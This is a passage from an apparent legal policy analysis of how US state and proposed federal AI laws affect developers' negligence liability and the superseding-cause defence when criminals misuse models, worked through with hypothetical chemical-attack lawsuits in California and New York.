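Even a clear exception for generally applicable state law might preserve less than it seems to. Just Security, a law and policy site, points to lawsuits over suicides and violence involving chatbots, brought under ordinary negligence and product liability law. The developers reply that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that they owed no duty of care. If courts accept both arguments, the exception would preserve very little. Just Security therefore argues that lawmakers should reject "generally applicable" as the test for which state laws survive. This objection is strongest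 for laws that fill a known gap, such as California's SB 243 on companion chatbots. It is weaker for chemical weapons, because courts have not yet decided whether developers owe strangers a duty of care, so victims could still argue that they do.

### When design and misuse overlap

So far, the analysis has assumed that a court can separate what the developer did from what the user did. Tran doubts that this will always be possible in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026), an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A generative model's output depends on both its design and the user's input. When a long conversation ends badly, the cause may be a foreseeable flaw in the product, an unusual way of using it, or both.

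Tran gives SB 243 as an easy case. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis, and an operator without one breaks the law regardless of what its users do. The case is harder when a state requires a company to keep monitoring its users, or to adapt its safeguards as their behaviour changes. A developer that failed to do so could argue that the state was really penalising it for what its users did.

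The argument also matters for weapons. A state could require developers to remove certain chemistry from the training data, which is plainly a design rule. But many of the best protections for a hosted model involve monitoring its users, and monitoring duties are the ones developers could most easily challenge under the White House wording.

Tran expects the effect to show up first in state legislatures, which would write narrower rules to avoid a challenge. That could produce clearer laws or discourage states from dealing with new dangers.

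Tran is less convincing on existing law. A seller can be liable for carelessly supplying someone who is obviously dangerous, yet the essay treats it as well established that companies are not liable for what third parties do with lawfully marketed products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the judge had only allowed the claims to proceed, but the essay describes the court as having resolved the matter as a design defect. These corrections support Tran's main point, because the boundary between design and misuse is even less settled than the essay suggests.

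### Section 230 and the platform's own part

Congress has protected some industries from liability for what other people do. Section 230, for example, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property.

Section 230 usually shields a platform from liability for what its users post, even if the platform was careless. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran complained to AOL, but more posts appeared and strangers kept calling with threats. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though it knew about the posts.

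A platform can still be liable for content it helped develop, as in the Roommates.com case. Some courts also allow claims about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, saying it had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles per hour before a fatal crash. A federal appeals court let the suit continue because it concerned the app's design, not anything the boys had posted.

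An AI developer would probably struggle to use Section 230 as a defence after a weapons attack. Because the model writes the instructions the user asks for, the developer looks at least partly responsible for creating them. According to Tran, no AI company had seriously tested the defence for AI-generated text by April 2026. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false claim ChatGPT made about him, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law without relying on Section 230. Tran suggests that companies prefer not to risk a ruling against them.

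### The gun makers' exceptions

Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the proposal to the legal defences of gun manufacturers. Congress created these defences in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of their products. The act avoids the ambiguity in "penalize" by listing both damages and penalties among the remedies it bars.

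It also deals more explicitly with the defendant's own fault. The main exceptions allow:

- claims against a seller who negligently supplied someone likely to misuse the gun, or whose breach of a safety statute amounts to negligence;
- claims against a maker or seller that knowingly broke a state or federal law on the sale or marketing of guns, if that violation was a proximate cause of the harm;
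- claims over a defect in design or manufacture.

The last exception has a large gap, because the act treats the shooter's conduct as the "sole proximate cause" if the shooter fired the gun deliberately and committed a crime in doing so. Congress thus made the superseding-cause argument automatic for those claims, so a jury can't consider whether the shooting was foreseeable.

The exception for knowing violations can expose a manufacturer to large claims. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, victims' families sued the rifle's maker, alleging that its advertisements promoted illegal violence and so broke Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices. The state's supreme court let that claim go ahead in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022.

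A similar exception for AI would make state safety laws more useful to victims. A developer that knowingly broke SB 53 could lose its immunity, even though SB 53 itself gives victims no right to sue. This would work only if the exception covered safety laws as well as sales and marketing laws, and if Congress had not already overridden SB 53. The White House recommended both ending state regulation of AI development and protecting developers from state penalties for third-party misuse, which together could leave no state safety law for a developer to violate.

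### Scenario A under the White House wording

Suppose Congress enacted the line about misuse as written, and nothing else from the framework, before the chemical attack in scenario A.

On a narrow reading, states would lose only the power to fine a developer because a user committed a crime, and none of the enacted frontier laws imposes such a fine. California could still seek a penalty for the skipped safeguard, because the developer broke its own framework. The injured people could still sue for negligence, and the developer could still argue that the user's crime was a superseding cause.

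On a broad reading, the victims could not recover any damages from the developer. If each of the 120 victims had losses of $1 million, they would be left with a $120 million claim against the attacker, who may be dead or penniless. This would hold whether the developer had skipped the safeguard by accident or its managers had knowingly dropped it to save money. Yet if the attacker had instead stolen the chemicals from a factory that carelessly left them unlocked, the victims could sue the factory under the ordinary rules.

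In reply, the victims could rely on the exception for general laws, if Congress had enacted that too. They could also argue that their claim concerned a defective product, because the model lacked the protection its developer had promised. This second argument resembles the opening Lowenstein Sandler identified, but the developer would say that the model had worked exactly as its user wished.

A law modelled on the gun makers' act would fall between these two readings. The victims might win if managers knew skipping the safeguard was illegal, but they would probably lose if an engineer had switched it off by mistake.

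### Bills that would change what victims can claim

No federal bill seems to have adopted the White House's wording on misuse. The proposals differ widely in what they would do instead.

| Proposal | Effect on claims over misuse | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (Senator Lummis) | little; protects developers when professionals rely on faulty outputs | introduced June 2025, not enacted |
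| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley) | lets injured people bring federal product liability claims | introduced September 2025, not enacted |
| Trump America AI Act (Senator Blackburn) | departs from the White House on developer liability; ends Section 230 | discussion draft of March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (Representatives Obernolte and Trahan) | pauses state laws on AI development for three years | discussion draft of June 2026 |
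| FRONTIER Act (Representatives Obernolte and Trahan) | replaces state frontier safety rules but keeps general law | introduced July 2026, in committee |
| Senate talks (Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | may create a federal duty of care and displace some state laws | no published text |

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act is the closest of these proposals to a liability shield, but it covers cases where a professional uses AI to serve a client. If a doctor used an AI system to help with a diagnosis and the system made an error that hurt the patient, the developer would be immune if it had published certain technical information about the model and had not been reckless or guilty of wilful misconduct. The rationale is that the doctor has the training to check the answer. The immunity would not apply in scenario A because the attacker is not a professional serving a client.

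The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, which would settle a question that makes current lawsuits uncertain. Injured people could sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that deploys a system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. In scenario A, the missing safeguard would be good evidence of a defective design, but the victims would still have to show that the defect caused their injuries. The bill would let states keep stronger protections, whereas the White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

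Senator Marsha Blackburn published her draft two days before the White House framework. Alston & Bird, a law firm, finds that the two mostly share priorities but differ on developer liability and Section 230. The draft would end Section 230 two years after enactment and give online platforms a duty of care towards children, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). An outline Blackburn released in December 2025 would also have let government lawyers and private parties sue AI developers over defective designs. Both supporters and opponents of developer liability could therefore claim to be following the president's agenda.

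Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. This proposal would go further in the direction of the AI LEAD Act.

### The FRONTIER Act and its preemption clause

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their first draft in June 2026. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on use or deployment, according to a Roll Call article carried by ArcaMax. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this language could displace all three state frontier laws.

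They introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. One clause would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the clause apparently covers existing laws despite the word "new". States would keep their generally applicable laws, which should include negligence law. Trahan's office says the narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June draft.

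The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would replace the state rules with similar federal ones. It copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including "materially contribute", but its weapons category also covers help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available. The federal definition could therefore cover the attack on a utility in scenario B, which the state definitions leave out, if the model helped to build the malicious software. But the bill's definitions don't explain what a cyber weapon is, so a developer could argue that ordinary hacking tools don't count.

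Developers would also have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A developer that left out a promised safeguard for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for the same violation in California. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal rules.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension order would normally cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. It would not bind someone running a downloaded copy independently.

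The bill does limit the liability of the organisations that check developers' work. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. If a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. In scenario A, a verifier that carelessly overlooked the missing safeguard would owe the 120 victims nothing. The utility in scenario B could not sue the verifier even for wilful misconduct, because it lost only property. Trahan's summary includes no similar protection for developers, but it also omits the verifiers' immunity.

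LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it.

### The Senate talks

Senators have discussed a stronger bill. In a Reuters report of 11 September, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), aides described a plan to give developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the plan, the government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

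The plan would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. An aide gave the example of a bad actor using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, which is very close to scenario A. Whether "their own laws" includes negligence law could matter more to victims than anything else in the bill. If negligence law is included and only the government can enforce the federal duty, victims would lose their claim against the developer without gaining a new one. If it isn't included, they could sue in state court and cite the federal duty as evidence of how careful the developer should have been.

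Nobody outside the talks could check, because the negotiators had published no text, as Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz told them that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election, in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

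## Do these laws take away the superseding-cause defence?

No enacted frontier AI law removes the superseding-cause defence, and SB 1047 would not have removed it either. If victims of a chemical attack sue a developer, the developer can still argue that the attacker's crime relieves it of responsibility, and New York's law expressly lets it blame someone else. But the laws may weaken the defence in practice, because they make developers publish documents about the kinds of crime they might later call unforeseeable.

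Legislatures sometimes rewrite causal rules, and when they do, they do so explicitly. In *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), the California Supreme Court held that a bar owner who illegally kept serving a drunk customer could be liable to a motorist the customer then hit. Seven years later the legislature rejected that decision by name and declared that drinking the alcohol, not serving it, was the proximate cause of such injuries. SB 53 contains no such provision, for or against developers.

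A bill could also make the defence largely irrelevant by imposing strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes making a developer that releases a model's weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any downstream use. Victims could sue directly, including in class actions, and could still bring negligence claims. The developer could dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, but apparently could not avoid liability just because a third party had committed the crime. None of the enacted laws goes nearly that far.

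### What the savings clauses protect

SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 have almost identical savings clauses. Under each clause, the statute's duties apply in addition to duties under other law, and the statute does not relieve anyone of those other duties or affect "any rights or remedies under existing law".

The clause mainly protects victims by preventing a developer from arguing that SB 53 has replaced negligence law, or that a company owes the public nothing beyond obeying SB 53.

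It is less clear whether "rights or remedies" includes defences. A developer could argue that raising a defence is a right. Victims could reply that the phrase pairs rights with remedies, which belong to people who have been wronged. The answer makes little difference, because courts generally presume that a statute leaves the common law unchanged unless the legislature clearly shows otherwise. A savings clause that doesn't mention defences therefore doesn't abolish them.

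The clause only stops the AI statute from relieving a developer of its duty of care. The superseding-cause defence comes from the common law, so the clause does not block it, though victims might also argue that a developer that wins on this defence has in effect been relieved of its duty.

Section 22606(e) of SB 1047's enrolled text was broader. It said the enforcement section "does not limit the application of other laws", which include the rules on superseding cause. Neither AGORA's copy of SB 53 nor the enrolled text of Illinois's *SB0315* has an equivalent sentence.

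| | Savings clause | Victims' right to sue for breach of the statute | Blaming somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | sections 22606(e) and 22608 | none provided | not mentioned |
| SB 53 | section 5(c) | none provided | not mentioned |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | sections 1422(4) and 1423 | expressly not created | mentioned, in a clause with a narrow opening |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text | section 1424 | expressly not created | expressly allowed |
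| SB 315 | section 30 | expressly not created | not mentioned |

### New York's clause on blaming others

Section 1427(3) of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides that nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm resulting from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident.

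The clause preserves a developer's argument that the attacker was responsible, but whether it succeeds depends on New York's ordinary rules on whether the crime was a foreseeable consequence of the developer's carelessness. "Responsible" does not have to mean solely responsible, so the clause also covers a request that the jury divide the fault.

The 2025 version, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), began "Nothing in this subdivision" instead of "Nothing in this article". A subdivision is one numbered paragraph of a section, and this one contained only the clause itself. Read literally, the clause meant only that it did not itself stop developers from blaming others, which was already clear. The 2026 text corrected this by referring to the whole article. The old version was wider in one way, since it also mentioned harm resulting from "a violation of this article", but most such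 harm would now count as resulting from a catastrophic risk or an incident.

The new clause still doesn't cover smaller developers. It also doesn't cover scenario B, where a criminal directs the model throughout an attack on a utility, if, as is probable, the attack involves no catastrophic risk or critical safety incident as the act defines them. Neither gap should matter, because no other provision of the act takes the defence away.

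The word "factor" may matter more. A New York developer could argue that the factor was the model itself, which behaved in a way nobody predicted. A court would probably answer that a company's own model is not "another" factor, but the act doesn't rule the argument out.

New York's repealed test for intervening human actors never governed private suits. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the test under "Liability Limitations", which could suggest that the repeal made developers easier to sue. The stronger clause on blaming others was the more relevant change for private suits.

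### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, which Assemblymember Maggy Krell wrote, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) announced the signing on 13 October 2025 and presented the law mainly as a response to chatbots that had encouraged children to hurt themselves.

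The new section of California's *Civil Code* still allows "any other affirmative defense", including evidence about causation or foreseeability. It also allows evidence about the comparative fault of other people and companies. A developer can therefore still argue that a human criminal was to blame.

Before the Senate added those protections, the trade group TechNet had complained that the bill would in effect impose strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that the bill did not change the basis of liability. It removed a theoretical defence that apparently nobody had used in California. Supporters' example came from Canada, where Air Canada lost a case in which it denied responsibility for discounts that its website's chatbot had wrongly promised.

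Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a utility's network and leaves it running overnight. AB 316 prevents the developer from arguing that the agent's own decisions broke the causal chain. The developer can still argue that the criminal broke it, which is the stronger argument in misuse cases.

The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) slightly overstates the effect of AB 316. In its hypothetical example, a company skips safety tests on its navigation software, and a self-driving car then speeds through a road closure and injures a pedestrian. According to the analysis, the pedestrian's claim "would succeed" under AB 316 if the pedestrian shows the design or testing flaws. But the pedestrian would also have to prove that those flaws caused the crash.

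### Using a broken statute to prove carelessness

If the statutes don't remove the defence expressly, victims might try to get round it by means of negligence per se, the rule that breaching a safety statute can establish, or raise a presumption of, carelessness. California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669* presumes that a person failed to take due care if:

- the person broke a statute, ordinance or regulation;
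- the breach proximately caused death or injury to a person or property;
- the injury came from the kind of event that the rule was designed to prevent;
- the victim belonged to the group that the rule was meant to protect.

Victims who rely on section 669 still face the superseding-cause defence, because the second condition requires proximate cause. If the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, the developer's breach was not a proximate cause and no presumption arises.

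The presumption would help with a different part of the case. If it applies, the victims don't have to prove that skipping a safeguard was careless. Instead, the developer must rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it did what a sensible company trying to obey the law would have done. A developer might be able to show this if its safeguard failed because of an undetectable fault in a supplier's software, but not if it switched the safeguard off to save money.

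The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* explain that the jury normally decides the first two conditions and the judge decides the last two. The notes also describe negligence per se as a presumption within an ordinary negligence claim, not a separate claim. Victims may therefore be able to use it even though SB 53 gives them no right to sue.

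### Whether a disclosure law sets a standard of care

The larger difficulty is that SB 53 mostly requires developers to write and publish documents. The California Court of Appeal considered a similar kind of rule in *California Service Station etc. Assn. v. American Home Assurance Co* (1998). A trade association for petrol stations and garages had agreed to market an insurer's policies to its members. A state regulation required the insurer to disclose how it had calculated past dividends, and the insurer had not done so. A jury awarded the association and related companies more than $3.3 million for negligence, but the trial judge overturned the award, and the appeals court upheld that decision.

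The court held that the presumption applies only if the defendant already owed a duty of care, so meeting the four conditions was not enough. Nobody owes a duty of care to disclose pricing information while negotiating a contract at arm's length. The court also held that an agency could not create such a duty without authority from the legislature. It added that the statutes behind the regulation prohibited misrepresentation, which resembles fraud more than carelessness.

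A developer would rely heavily on this case. SB 53's ban on false statements looks like a rule against misrepresentation, and its publication duties resemble the dividend disclosure. But the association had lost only money, and the court distinguished cases about warnings of physical danger, including *Tarasoff*, in which a therapist's patient killed a woman he had threatened. The court also repeated that a statute can create a duty of care without providing for civil liability. Victims of a chemical attack would argue that their case is much closer to *Tarasoff* than to this one.

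California authorities differ somewhat on the presumption's effect. The 1998 court held that it concerns only the standard of care, so the victim must prove the duty separately. But a 2014 decision, quoted in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 419. Presumption of Negligence per se (Causation Only at Issue)*, describes a victim as borrowing a statute to prove both the duty and the standard of care. The decision also confirms that the victim must still prove causation. Victims could cite it, but they would be wise to prove the duty separately too.

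SB 53 does not forbid victims to use it as evidence, although a legislature can keep a safety rule out of negligence suits. For some years, California limited the use of workplace safety rules in negligence suits against parties other than the worker's employer. In *Elsner v. Uveges*, a roofer whose ankle was injured when a scaffold collapsed wanted to rely on those rules. The California Supreme Court concluded that the legislature had since amended the law to allow this, but too late to apply to the roofer's case.

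### Which breaches would help victims

A developer's failure to publish a framework would rarely help victims who sue. That failure does not normally lead to a chemical attack, and they would struggle to show that publication would have prevented one.

A failure to report an incident could matter more. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and use the model to kill one person in March. The developer doesn't report the incident, and in June the same thieves injure 120 people. A report might have led the police to them. SB 53's findings say that incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", which suggests that reporting is meant partly to prevent further harm. New York's findings mention only monitoring, so the argument is slightly weaker there.

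The best candidate for removing the defence is a large developer's duty to comply with its own framework. If a developer promised a safeguard against chemical weapons in its framework and then skipped it, that breach could plausibly lead to an attack. SB 53's findings mention "malicious uses" and biological attacks among the dangers, so an attack by a third party looks like the kind of event the legislature had in mind.

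But the company wrote its framework itself. Horvitz & Levy's *Violation of conditional use permit is not negligence per se* (2025) reports a California appeals decision that violating a conditional use permit, which sets rules for how one business may use its property, did not create a presumption of negligence. A developer could compare its framework to a permit, since both bind only one company. Victims would reply that SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so skipping a safeguard also violates the statute. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

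The findings also differ by one word. Both legislatures intend to create more transparency and expect public safety to depend partly on developers "taking due care". California's joined the two ideas with "but" and New York's with "and". A developer in California could argue that "but" separates the act's purpose, transparency, from care, which the legislature left to other law, though this argument is harder to make in New York.

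SB 53 gives regulators a framework to enforce and gives courts useful evidence, but the duty of care still comes from negligence law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes too far in suggesting that SB 53 itself creates a duty of care, which judges as well as regulators can assess.

### Negligence per se in New York

New York courts treat an unexcused breach of a state statute as negligence in itself if the statute imposes a specific duty that protects people like the victim. A breach of a local ordinance or an agency's rule is only evidence of negligence. Proving a breach of the RAISE Act could therefore help a victim's case more than proving a breach of rules that the state's new AI office makes under it.

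Developers would object that the legislature refused to let individuals sue. Under the 2025 text, nothing in the act would "establish" a private right of action, and the replacement widened this to "establish, authorize or create". Some federal courts applying New York law have rejected negligence per se claims in data-breach suits because individuals had no right to sue under the federal statute involved. A judge could reject a claim based on RAISE for the same reason.

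The victims would answer that section 1424 preserves their existing rights, including the right to sue for negligence. That should protect the negligence claim, but the section doesn't specify how much weight the breach should carry. A cautious judge would probably let the jury consider the skipped safeguard as some evidence of carelessness, without instructing jurors that the breach was conclusive.

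### Crimes that a duty exists to prevent

Victims have a good answer to the superseding-cause defence even if they cannot use negligence per se. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a guard who carelessly leaves a door open cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) reaches a similar result by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

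Courts have applied the idea to safety laws. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver in Washington left a truck unlocked in an alley with the key in the ignition, which broke a traffic rule. A thief took it and ran someone over. The federal appeals court held that the theft did not excuse the truck's owner, because the rule existed to protect the public from that danger.

SB 1047 would have fitted this reasoning well, because its duty of reasonable care covered critical harm done by criminals. A developer that breached that duty would have found it very hard to argue that a criminal's use of the model was a superseding cause.

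The enacted laws fit less well. Leaving a framework unpublished is wrong because it keeps the public and the government uninformed, and a chemical attack is a remote consequence of that. ARI preferred the 2025 RAISE text for its safeguard duty and release ban. When New York repealed those provisions, victims lost the clearest statutory duties they could have cited.

Plaintiffs may not need a statutory duty, because the Restatement's rule also applies to ordinary negligence. If a reasonable developer would have blocked requests for help with chemical weapons, failing to block them is careless because somebody might use the help in an attack. The attack is then the risk that made the failure careless, whatever SB 53 requires. The difficult step is persuading the judge that the developer owed the victims a duty of care.

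### Published risk assessments as evidence

Courts generally let a victim use a company's own statements against it, so a published framework or transparency report can become evidence. If a developer reported that its model raised the share of novices who could plan a chemical attack from 10% to 40% in tests, it would find it hard to convince a jury that it had no reason to expect such an attack.

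A less alarming report would help the developer. If careful tests found that novices did no better with the model than without it, the attack would have been harder to foresee. The victims would then examine how good the tests were. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact sensitive passages but require them to keep the unredacted information for five years, so victims could ask for it.

California and New York exempt incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, but neither exemption mentions lawsuits. Victims could still ask the court to order the developer to produce its own copies, though the developer might object on other grounds, such as trade secrets.

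A risk assessment can show that the developer knew about a danger, but it doesn't prove that the developer owed the victims a duty or that a safeguard would have worked. California's Evidence Code also prevents victims from using precautions taken after an attack to prove earlier carelessness, so that companies are not afraid to improve.

Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of being sued can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a company runs a test and the results are alarming, victims' lawyers could use them as evidence against it. The frontier laws partly counteract this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their assessments. But they leave much of the content to the company, so one that fears lawsuits can still choose gentler tests and vaguer wording. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough, and that governments or neutral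 experts should also have the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly.

### What compliance proves

A developer that obeyed the statute will want to show the jury this as evidence of reasonable care. Compliance is usually relevant but rarely conclusive, because a statute may require less than a reasonable company would do. The savings clauses support this, since they prevent the frontier laws from relieving developers of other duties.

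Compliance with SB 53 may do little to show that a company took reasonable care. ARI points out that nothing in the law stops a big company from declaring that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company that published that statement and acted on it would have complied, but this might not persuade a jury that it had been careful. Compliance with a detailed framework that outside experts had reviewed would be much better evidence of care.

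A developer can also be judged against other companies' documents. Lawfare notes that courts consider failures to meet safety-oriented industry standards. Before SB 53, a victim might have needed expensive experts to establish what other developers did, but now the largest developers have to publish their frameworks. If five of them use a safeguard and the sixth doesn't, the sixth will need a good explanation, even if it followed its own framework.

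Compliance helps a developer argue that it wasn't careless, but none of this evidence makes a crime a superseding cause. If the jury believes the developer wasn't careless, the victims lose, and the jury doesn't need to consider the attacker's role.

### The European rule on third parties

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with third parties far more directly. Under article 13, a third party's part in causing the damage does not reduce or remove a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product was also a cause. The directive treats software as a product, and its recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured in scenario A would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If they proved both, the developer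 could not avoid liability by blaming the attacker, although it could try to recover the money from him. The utility in scenario B could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can.

### Scenario A as a lawsuit in California

Suppose one of the 120 people seriously injured in the chemical attack sues the developer in California for negligence. She alleges that the developer skipped a safeguard it had promised in its framework, and so gave the attacker the help he needed. She also asks the court to presume negligence under section 669 because the developer breached SB 53.

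The developer first asks the judge to dismiss the claim, arguing that it owed the plaintiff no duty. California courts generally don't require people to protect strangers from criminals unless they have a special relationship or helped to create the danger. The plaintiff answers that the developer did help to create it, because its model gave the attacker expertise he didn't have. If she wins that argument, she can demand internal documents and the attacker's conversations with the model.

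The next dispute is whether the developer was careless. The published promise helps her even if the judge refuses to apply the presumption, because it suggests the developer considered the safeguard practical and worthwhile.

Factual cause may be harder to prove. Suppose tests show that the missing safeguard blocks 95% of dangerous requests, but a determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. After 14 attempts it is about 51%, so the attacker would more likely than not have got through even with the safeguard. After 60 attempts it is about 95%.

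Her lawyers would respond that a good safeguard does more than refuse requests. If it also closed the account after five refusals, the attacker would have had only about a 23% chance of getting through, unless he opened new accounts. The case could therefore depend on how patient the attacker was and on details of the safeguard that only the developer knows. The developer would add that the attacker could have used a rival's model. She would need evidence that he had tried other models without success, or that they would have refused him.

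If she proves all this, the superseding-cause defence probably fails. California's model instruction requires the developer to prove that it had no reason to foresee this kind of crime, but the developer's own framework describes measures against it.

The attacker's share of the fault can still reduce what the developer pays. In California, careless defendants can each be liable for all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for their own share of other losses, such as pain and suffering. Suppose the victim has $600,000 of economic losses and $400,000 of other losses, and the jury assigns 80% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the developer. The developer owes all $600,000 plus 20% of the $400,000, or $680,000.

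### Scenario A as a lawsuit in New York

In New York, the victim would make the same basic claim and cite the developer's breach of the framework that RAISE requires. The developer would cite section 1427(3), but that section only allows it to argue that the attacker was responsible and would not get the case dismissed.

The developer's best argument would probably be that it owed the victims no duty of care. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe shooting victims a duty to market and distribute their guns carefully. The judges worried about how many people might sue and how little control the makers had over criminals. But they left room for a duty if a defendant was a direct link in the causal chain and realistically able to prevent the harm. A developer that runs the model on its own computers and could have refused the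 attacker's requests fits that description much better than a gun maker does. A developer that published the weights has a stronger case for comparing itself to the gun makers.

The skipped safeguard might also carry less weight than in California. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), the same court held that breaking a company's internal rules is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rules demand more than reasonable care. The developer would argue that its framework is an internal policy of that kind. The victim would reply that the framework is no longer purely internal, because state law requires the developer to follow it.

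She could rely on *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), in which a driver had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site, badly burning a worker. New York's highest court held that an intervening act does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant careless. The driver was not a criminal, but the reasoning matches the Restatement's. If the developer was careless because it left a route open to poisoners, a poisoner's use of that route should not excuse the developer.

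New York divides losses differently from California. A defendant with no more than 50% of the fault generally pays only its share of the damages for pain and suffering, while one with a larger share can owe the full amount. With 20% of the fault, the developer would owe $680,000 in either state. With 60%, it would owe $840,000 in California and the full $1 million in New York. The developer therefore has a strong reason to use section 1427(3) even if the superseding-cause defence is hopeless. Persuading the jury to blame the attacker a little more could save it $160,000 for each victim with similar losses.

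### No rulings so far

No court appears to have cited SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 on superseding cause. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, and no chemical attack like the one in scenario A has led to a lawsuit under California's. Courts may first settle some of the underlying questions in other suits against AI developers. Those that Ramakrishnan lists include *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, both about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Rulings in those cases could help establish when a developer owes its users a duty of care, but not necessarily whether it owes one to a stranger whom a user attacks.
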